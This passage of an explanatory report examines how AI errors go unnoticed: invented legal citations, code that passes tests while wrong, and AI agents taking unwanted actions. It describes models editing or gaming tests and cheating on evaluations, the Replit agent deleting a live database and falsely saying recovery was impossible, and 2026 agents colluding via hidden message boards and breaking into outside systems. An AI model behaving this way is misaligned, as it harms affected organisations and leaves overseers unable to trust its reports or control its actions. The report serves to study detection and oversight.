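Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has recorded many more such cases since. His database listed 1,455 on May 17, 2026. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184 by October 10, 1,492 of them in the United States. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves. Legal Reader gives 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025.

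With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Someone therefore had to check the filing, and a judge had to write about the result. The number of cases could grow because more people use AI, more lawyers look up their opponents' citations, or judges mention the problem more often. An error rate can't be calculated from it, since nobody knows how many filings used AI without errors. Charlotin notes that the total number of fake citations must be larger.

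To estimate how many errors go unnoticed, researchers would have to check a random sample of filings, including those that nobody suspected. Even that estimate would probably be too low for AI text in general, because an opponent in court gains by finding a mistake, and a company's internal memo usually has no such reader.

Judges, who are supposed to check lawyers' work, have made the same error. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeals decision and quoted legislative text that nobody had enacted. A law clerk had used an AI tool in drafting it. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case. An Oklahoma judge has acknowledged that one of his orders contained two citations invented by ChatGPT. Lawyers use court orders to check other people's claims, so a false citation in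 an order could pass for independent confirmation. Invented cases can also spread by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm in the Mata case cited three of the fake decisions as authorities in their own brief, but caught and corrected the mistake.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind part of the country's welfare rules. Deloitte's final report was dated July 4, 2025, and the department published it that month. Correspondence released by the department shows that it learned of errors in the report from a journalist on August 22, seven weeks after the report's date.

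The journalist had heard from Chris Rudge, an academic who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University. He had come across a reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He knew at once that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

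Crawford confirmed that this book and a second one cited in the report did not exist. Both titles resembled those of her blog posts, and she had written a real book on the rule of law. The invented books were therefore close enough to her actual work to convince a reader who knew her only slightly. According to the journalist, Deloitte also cited an article that did not appear to exist and a real article under the wrong title. Deloitte used the real article to support a point about system design, but the journalist said it was about something else.

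Deloitte then reviewed the whole report, and a corrected version replaced the original. The firm also had to revise its summary of a federal court case, which had included an invented quotation from the judge. It maintained that the corrections did not affect any finding or recommendation.

The employment department took longer to learn the cause. It had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyze computer code, and Deloitte's staff at first described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. On September 2, Deloitte wrote to a different department, Finance, that it had also used AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that nobody had told it this, and asked Deloitte to return the last payment, A$97,587.11. Deloitte (2025) apologized on October 14 and acknowledged that it had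 not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

### Readers who know the field or have the source

Rudge spotted the false reference without a database or a long investigation because it contradicted what he knew Crawford had written. Experts should generally do better than the lay readers who ranked 59 or 60% of answer pairs correctly, but one success does not show how much better. Nobody recorded how many experts read the same pages of the Deloitte report without noticing the false reference.

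The advantage also seems narrow. All four works the journalist listed concerned law or welfare, which is Rudge's area. According to Paoli, the corrected report also dropped references to nonexistent work by software engineering experts, which a welfare law researcher would have had little reason to doubt. Schwartz had practiced law for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm told the judge that he was completely unfamiliar with the federal bankruptcy issue he was researching. The physicians were working within their own profession and still lost about 12 points on average.

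A reader who has the source can rely less on judgment. Even someone who knows nothing about the subject can look up a citation in a law database and see whether the case at that volume and page is the one in the brief. Seeing that a real article does not support a claim takes longer, and finding what a summary has left out takes longer still. In all three cases, though, checking the source can show whether the text is wrong, which rereading the text often cannot.

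Running text through an AI tool again is a poor substitute for checking its sources, at least if the tool does not consult them. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but, by his own account, never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist.

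## Wrong code that runs and passes its tests

Failures in AI-written code are generally harder to notice than a stall warning that shakes the control column, but easier to notice than errors in a plausible paragraph. Some code failures stop the program and print a message, while others have no visible effect.

### From an error message to no symptom

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests catch some faults that neither a compiler (the tool that translates code into a form the computer can run) nor a trial run reveals. The table orders the failures of code from most to least noticeable.

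| Failure | Example | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not compile | A missing bracket | Anyone who tries to build the program |
| The program crashes | Division by zero | Anyone who runs that part of it |
| A test fails | A total of 90 where the test expects 100 | Anyone who runs the tests |
| The program runs but gives a wrong result | An average that leaves out the last row | Someone who knows or works out the right answer |
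| The code is insecure or hard to maintain | A login page that an attacker can bypass | A security specialist, an attacker, or the next programmer to change it |

Failures further down the table take more knowledge to notice. A missing bracket stops any program, while a test fails only if somebody has already written down the right answer. An insecure program may give correct results every time its owner uses it. The order is approximate because even an error that crashes the program goes unnoticed until the faulty line runs. A mistake in the code for February 29 can stay hidden for almost four years.

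Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for silent failures in AI-written code. They checked the code for valid syntax and working functions, then scanned it for known security weaknesses and for ways a user's input could reach a dangerous command. They manually reviewed code that passed the first two checks but failed a later one, and confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems.

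In one case, the agent had to repair a program that built an operating-system command from a user's input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. The overall figure of about 17% does not apply to everyday programming, since every task concerned security and every run used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model.

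### A function that passes three tests

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that finds the median, the middle value of a list of numbers, and gets this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. Its three tests check that the median of 7 alone is 7, the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, and the median of 9, 4, 1, 7 and 2 is 4. The function passes all three, and the tests run every line of it, so a code coverage tool would report 100%.

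All three lists have an odd number of values. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle values, but this function returns the higher one. For salaries of 30, 40, 60 and 200 thousand dollars, it returns 60 instead of 50. The answer looks plausible because it is one of the salaries and lies near the middle of the list.

A test with four values would expose the fault, but only if somebody thought of that case. If the same model wrote the function and the tests, both may leave it out. Two other checks don't depend on anyone thinking of even-length lists:

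- Python's standard library already has a median function. A programmer can run both functions on a few hundred random lists and look for differences, which would appear almost at once.
- If every number in a list changes sign, the median should change sign too. For the four salaries the function returns 60, but for the same numbers with minus signs it returns −40. The two results contradict each other, even if nobody knows the right answer.

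Larger programs have the same weakness where their features interact. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see tests of each feature but not tests that combined them. For a database program, the visible tests covered selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and the hidden ones used queries that could need all three. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but the hidden tests exposed failures. *SpecBench* treats the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. Some of the gap may instead come from unfinished work, because combining features is harder than building each one.

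### Removing the symptom but not the fault

When a user reports a crash, an AI system can stop the crash without repairing anything. For example, a program that converts invoices from euros to dollars might crash whenever the exchange-rate service is offline. Programmers call this kind of error an exception, and they can write code that catches it and lets the program continue. This is useful if the program then tries again or tells the user that no rate is available.

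The same technique can also hide the failure. If the code catches the exception and does nothing, the program may skip the invoice. If it substitutes an invented exchange rate of 1.0, an invoice for 1,000 euros becomes one for 1,000 dollars. The user would have noticed a crash, but the invoice looks normal. The Royal Majesty's GPS display also looked normal after the receiver lost the satellite signal.

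Some generated programs report success when they have failed. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes scripts that analyzed a dataset and printed a success message but never saved the processed data. The error appeared only when the next program in the sequence tried to open the missing file and failed.

A false sign of success can mislead an agent too. In a case from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an agent ran a command to edit a file. The command found no matching text and changed nothing, but still returned a success code. When the bug remained, the agent abandoned a sound plan for a worse one.

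*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system. The system's most distinctive failure was a fluent report about a crisis that did not exist, produced while every component was working. Its thousands of tests, together with other automatic checks, prevented 87% of incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones. The best detector was a person reading the output. This is only one system, but the finding fits the median example, because a test can catch only the kind of fault its author had in mind.

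### Code written to fit the test

An agent that can see a test can write code that does nothing except pass it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by altering tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any model whose code passed had broken these rules.

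A model can pass a test by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. Some models edited the test anyway. Others wrote code that returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or that counted the calls to a function to give a different answer the second time. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems.

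These rates come from tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and from models about a year old. They don't measure how often agents fit code to tests in ordinary work, where the right solution also passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a subtler example from a date-handling library, where an agent wrote a condition based on the setup of a visible test. Such code may work for the tested setup and fail for others, and a reviewer has less reason to suspect it than to suspect a line that singles out the number 7.

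### How much a score depends on catching the shortcuts

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

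METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

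METR's usual method counts these attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because that leaves several of the long tasks with no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

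All three estimates come from the same runs. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have reached roughly the highest, which is more than 20 times the lowest. The lowest may also be wrong, because the model might have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, and any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. The gap also looks larger than it would on a better set of tasks, since METR's suite does not give reliable estimates at such lengths. Based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, METR thinks the model's software abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models.

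OpenAI had to approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

People can also judge code by reading it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared such judgments with the results of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a program, and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without telling them who or what had written each one.

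The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, but after METR adjusted for this, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejections do not mean that half of the changes gave wrong results. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Its estimated time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

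Maintainers know their projects well, and other reviewers may do worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training can make wrong programs harder to catch. They first found that people checking a program wrote only about 2.4 simple tests for it. They then trained a small coding model by rewarding it for passing each problem's two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval.

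Ten students with programming experience judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had 10 minutes for each program and could run it. The training barely changed how many problems the model solved, but the students accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6% before the training. The wrong programs could now pass every test a student wrote, and they were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training, so they had not become careless. However, there were only ten students, and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant.

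*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that developers now train coding agents mostly on whether their code passes hidden tests. It finds that on hard problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. This evidence concerns code that exploits automated tests, but Wen and colleagues showed earlier that similar code can get past people too.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

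If AI-written code contained many more faults, we might expect companies to undo more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer had 44.3 merged pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The paper attributes a gain of roughly 1.5 times to AI use after accounting for other changes over the period.

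The usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

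Reverts are a weaker measure of errors that nobody noticed, because someone has to find a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%.

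An invented example shows how a revert rate can stay the same while errors increase:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 160 (8%) |
| Share of faults noticed and reverted | One half | One quarter |
| Reverts | 20 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Faulty changes left in the program | 20 | 120 |

The study does not show that this happened at the company, but its revert figures would look much the same if it had. A stable error rate with stable detection would also produce them, so the revert rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Reverts per developer did rise, by 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer rose by 1.8 times. Some faults, especially security holes and code that is difficult to change, also take longer to appear than the period the study covered.

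To tell the two possibilities apart, the company could ask experienced engineers to inspect a random sample of merged changes from before and after the goal, without telling them which period each change came from. It could also plant known faults in a safe copy of the program and record how many the reviewers find.

Review seems to have declined because there were many more changes to review, not because reviewers trusted AI-written code more than human code. The number of changes each reviewer handled roughly doubled. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

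Evidence from elsewhere on the review of AI-written code is mixed. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a typical gap of 8 percentage points in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests across 224 organizations, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones.

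### Insecure code that its author believes is safe

Like reviewers, people who write code with an AI assistant can overestimate it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which 47 people, mostly students, worked on five security-related programming tasks. The 33 who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote insecure solutions more often than the others on four of the five tasks, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

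A later experiment with professionals had a milder result. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 developers complete one task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and another without it. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but did not significantly affect its security. Only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone that they would evaluate the code's security. Many developers did not realize that their finished code was insecure.

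One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and a common mistake is to accept every certificate without checking it. The program then connects and exchanges data normally, even with an attacker who impersonates the server, so the user sees the same thing whether or not the connection is safe. Mousavi and colleagues found that asking Copilot specifically about security helped but did not prevent every mistake.

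### Why code may be easier to check than a cockpit

These failures are arguably much easier to expose than the one the 737 MAX crews faced. A programmer can run the same input again, change one line and see what happens. The Lion Air pilots could not stop the aircraft to find out whether the stick shaker and the moving trim wheel had the same cause. A failed test shows the expected and actual results, while the pilots' alerts pointed to several checklists. A programmer can also usually restore the previous version within minutes.

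Some of the shortcuts have simple remedies too. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but left the other tricks possible. When the researchers let GPT-5 stop and report that a task was impossible, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

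For some programs, a proof can replace testing. Programmers write an exact definition of the correct result, and software checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. No such proof exists for the median function above under the usual definition of a median, because the function fails on lists with an even number of values. But the definition can also be wrong. If it required only "the item halfway along the sorted list", the faulty function would satisfy it.

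These advantages are greatest once someone suspects a fault. It is then usually easier to diagnose and repair than a fault in an aircraft, at least while the program is still in testing and an agent has not yet run it on a live system. But the fault can be harder to notice than the one the MAX pilots faced, because the median function gives no sign of error until someone tries an even number of values and knows what the answer should be.

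## Unwanted actions by AI agents and how they were discovered

An AI agent with access to live systems runs its own commands, whereas a faulty function does no damage until someone runs it. The agent can therefore delete records or enter another organization's computers while the user is busy elsewhere, and no error message appears if the commands all work.

### Valid commands that nobody asked for

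A computer checks whether a command is valid and whether the account has permission to use it, but it usually can't tell whether the command is what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

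Looking up and deleting jobs are both routine. The deletion is a failure only if the user meant a different job, and a record of the commands does not show which job the user meant. The user knows, but may see only a message that the cancellation succeeded.

Sometimes the result of an unwanted action looks like what the user requested. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Someone who asked for a cleanup expects branches to disappear, much as the Turkish Airlines crew expected the engines to be idling.

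Anthropic calls this overeager behavior. The agent works toward the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized, and the action looks like reasonable problem-solving. An agent could also make the same deletion because it misunderstood what the command affects or followed instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, and the command alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

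An automated checker that sees both the user's request and the agent's command can still miss unwanted actions. Anthropic tested one on 52 real overeager actions, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

### What the Replit agent did and what it reported

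Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from a user's instructions. In July 2025 it deleted a live database belonging to the company of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) records his claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

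According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his project and then questioned the agent about it. The agent's answers included accurate statements, a false one, and one that nobody could check.

| Question | The agent's answer | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it delete the database? | Yes | Lemkin had already found the loss, and Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
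| Did it have permission? | No, it had ignored an instruction to show all changes first | Lemkin's instructions |
| Why did it do so? | It "panicked" | None |
| Could Lemkin get the data back? | No, it had destroyed every version | He restored the data |

The admissions come from screenshots Lemkin posted, which SFist (2025) describes. The agent's answer about recovery could have done the most harm. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) impossible, but that it then worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up the answer or did not have information about the recovery options.

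The word "panicked" is harder to assess. The agent produced it after the deletion, in reply to an accusing question, and a person apologizing for the same mistake might well have written it. It does not show what caused the agent to run the command. A language model can generate a confession as easily as a denial, but readers may find this one more believable because the admissions around it are accurate and people seldom confess to things they have not done.

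People's reports can mislead too, as the LNI043 captain's incomplete maintenance entry did. An agent may be able to consult a record of its commands when it writes a report, but the report may still not match it. In this case the reliable evidence came from the database and from Replit's confirmation.

Before the deletion, Lemkin had already complained that the agent had made up data and overwritten code. He had also asked it to write an apology email, which he thought contained lies or half-truths. At the end of the eighth day he was still positive about the agent, partly because of its writing. Although he had noticed these failures, the agent still had access to the live database.

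### Seven incidents from 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of cases in which agents had reached systems outside their assigned tasks, mostly during training or testing. The detection delay in the table is the time from the action to when the developer or an affected organization first noticed it. The table leaves out public disclosure, which often came later.

| Incident and date | Who noticed | By what sign | Detection delay |
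|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three companies' systems, from April | Anthropic, by July 30 | Nothing that the companies themselves noticed | Under four months |
| OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another, May 12 | An OpenAI team, in late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | About two weeks |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 18 | OpenAI, in mid-August | A review of earlier training and test runs | About two months |
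| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Several unusual signals that together indicated an intrusion | Five days at most; nine days to find the source |
| OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own research network, July 13–19 | OpenAI, on July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Up to six days |
| Agents contacted US government websites, before late September | OpenAI, and the outside research lab Transluce | Two separate investigations of agents' past activity | Unknown |
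| Agents entered Indian organizations' systems, before October 15 | The AI developers | Internal reviews | Unknown |

In most of these cases, the affected organizations did not find the intrusion themselves. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports this about both the Indian organizations and the three companies in Anthropic's disclosure. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the misconfigured tests in which Claude models breached those three companies date back to April.

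The Indian cases suggest that the organizations noticed nothing because a login with a valid password looks like a login by an authorized user, unless someone checks who is using the password and for what. Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, reports an advisory from Cert-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency. The agents had read business records, including personal data, using credentials and connection settings that the organizations had left exposed.

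The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes an agent that was working on research data from an American company and ended up in the systems of an Indian firm that had done work for that company. A senior official told the newspaper that the damage was limited because the AI companies found the activity in time, but this assessment was preliminary and based partly on what those companies had disclosed.

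Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did notice an intrusion quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software used a language model to sort through security signals, and that several signals combined revealed the attack. The agents also took many thousands of actions over a weekend, which gave Hugging Face far more to notice than a single visit to a statistics portal would.

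### From discovery to disclosure

The Medicare incident shows how much time can pass after discovery. The Medicare portal publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*, a Greek news report, says that, according to OpenAI, its models were looking for Australian statistics during an internal evaluation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says the agent got past the portal's blocks and reached public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of access to individual Medicare details.

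OpenAI discovered in mid-August that its agent had got into a Medicare portal, and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access. About two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI noticed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes the message as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read it on September 11, and the agency that runs the portal alerted Australia's cyber intelligence service on September 15. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

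Disclosure was faster in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face announced the attack within days, on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on July 21, the day after discovering it.

OpenAI found the Medicare portal access only because the Hugging Face attack, a more conspicuous failure, had led it to review earlier runs. By then, the access had gone unnoticed for weeks.

A developer's review can also miss unwanted actions. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian report based on the Associated Press, OpenAI found that its agents had taken public information from US government sites in unexpected ways. Transluce separately found a crude, unsuccessful attack on a US Department of Education site by agents apparently linked to OpenAI, as well as activity on other federal and state sites, some of which it could not firmly attribute to OpenAI.

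The table can't show a typical detection delay for AI agents because, like the count of court cases, it includes only failures that somebody found. It leaves out the incidents with the longest delays, which nobody has noticed yet. Most of the incidents in the table also happened in training or tests, where developers kept records they could search later and some agents had fewer safeguards than customers' agents have.

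### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognize its source, but there had been signs of trouble before the attack began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal service they shared. In late May, a team saw that the agents were doing this and that they had internet access they were not supposed to have.

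Two more warnings followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed.

The crash was impossible to overlook, and OpenAI's security team responded by removing exposed credentials, blocking one route that the agents had used and rebuilding the service. The rebuild unintentionally erased the message board. But the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant, and the evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had created a new board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

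OpenAI repaired the service that had crashed, and the agents went back to using it in the same way. Similarly, the maintenance work between the two Lion Air flights left the bad sensor in place. Both organizations had detected a problem without diagnosing it, and someone in each knew a fact that would have helped the people making the repair.

OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. This is easier to see in hindsight, when people know which alerts mattered. Staff on call in June may have seen many alerts about agents doing strange but harmless things, and treating each one as an emergency would have stopped a lot of work.

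OpenAI identified the attacker by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes an OpenAI talk at a security conference. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the material its agents had used and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realized only then that its agents were the attacker.

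### How closely people watch their agents

Agents in ordinary use often have a person who can approve or stop their actions. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

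A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it.

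Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. If they refused harmless commands about 3% of the time, as users do with requests in ordinary work, their overall sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, compared with 1.4 for the imagined reviewer. After 50 requests it was only about 0.2, which means the dangerous command stood out very little from the harmless ones.

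This calculation is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing different work. Testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Nobody in the study had their own code or data to lose, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic also had a reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people for approval does not keep them safe, but points out that the automated check would still have let 11% through.

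Users are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, and reject 39% of plans. A plan is easier to compare with the original request than a single command is. But the rejection rate does not prove that people find errors in plans more reliably, because they may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach.

People can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

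| Behavior | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and it would mean that approving less does not always mean paying less attention. The experienced users may also be different sorts of people from the new ones, since users who disliked the product would have stopped using it.

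The interruption rate is a poor measure of how many unwanted actions people catch. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To interrupt an unwanted action, the user also has to see something on the screen and recognize it as wrong, and there may be no such sign, as with the cancelled job.

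People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted a human as involved when none was. Few people are likely to watch the longest Claude Code turns from start to finish. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

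Two findings are more reassuring. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million sampled actions were irreversible, so users could undo most mistakes once they noticed them. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can alert users to a doubtful step before the agent takes it, but only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

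### Repeated trim commands and changing actions

MCAS repeated one action in response to one false input, so the LNI043 captain could predict the next nose-down movement and cut power to the stabilizer trim without knowing that the software existed. An AI agent that meets an obstacle can try something else, so its next action may be completely different from its last.

In July, after OpenAI's repairs erased the agents' first message board, the agents created another within days by a different method. An alert designed to recognize the first method could have missed the second. The agents also divided the work, with some looking for credentials while others passed on messages or looked for ways in, so someone reading one agent's commands would have seen only part of the attack.

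Another difficulty is that an agent may give a persuasive reason for what it does. During the attack, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued. To anyone who read only its last entries, the action would have looked approved, although no person had approved it.

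Anthropic's automated checker for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, partly so that the agent's account of its own actions cannot influence the verdict.

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before acting, and developers can read it. This reasoning contained the clearest signs of trouble. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. Pilots of the 737 MAX had no such explanation of why the stabilizer was moving.

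The agents' reasoning also helped explain their actions. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the answer to their test, which is hard to explain from their commands alone. Their messages showed that they believed the answer was not enough, because they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this.

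This reasoning came before the actions it concerned, whereas the Replit agent said it had "panicked" only after it had acted. The reasoning is therefore better evidence, although it may still leave out or misstate what led to an action.

OpenAI had software that could search such reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack using what it had learned about this kind of behavior.

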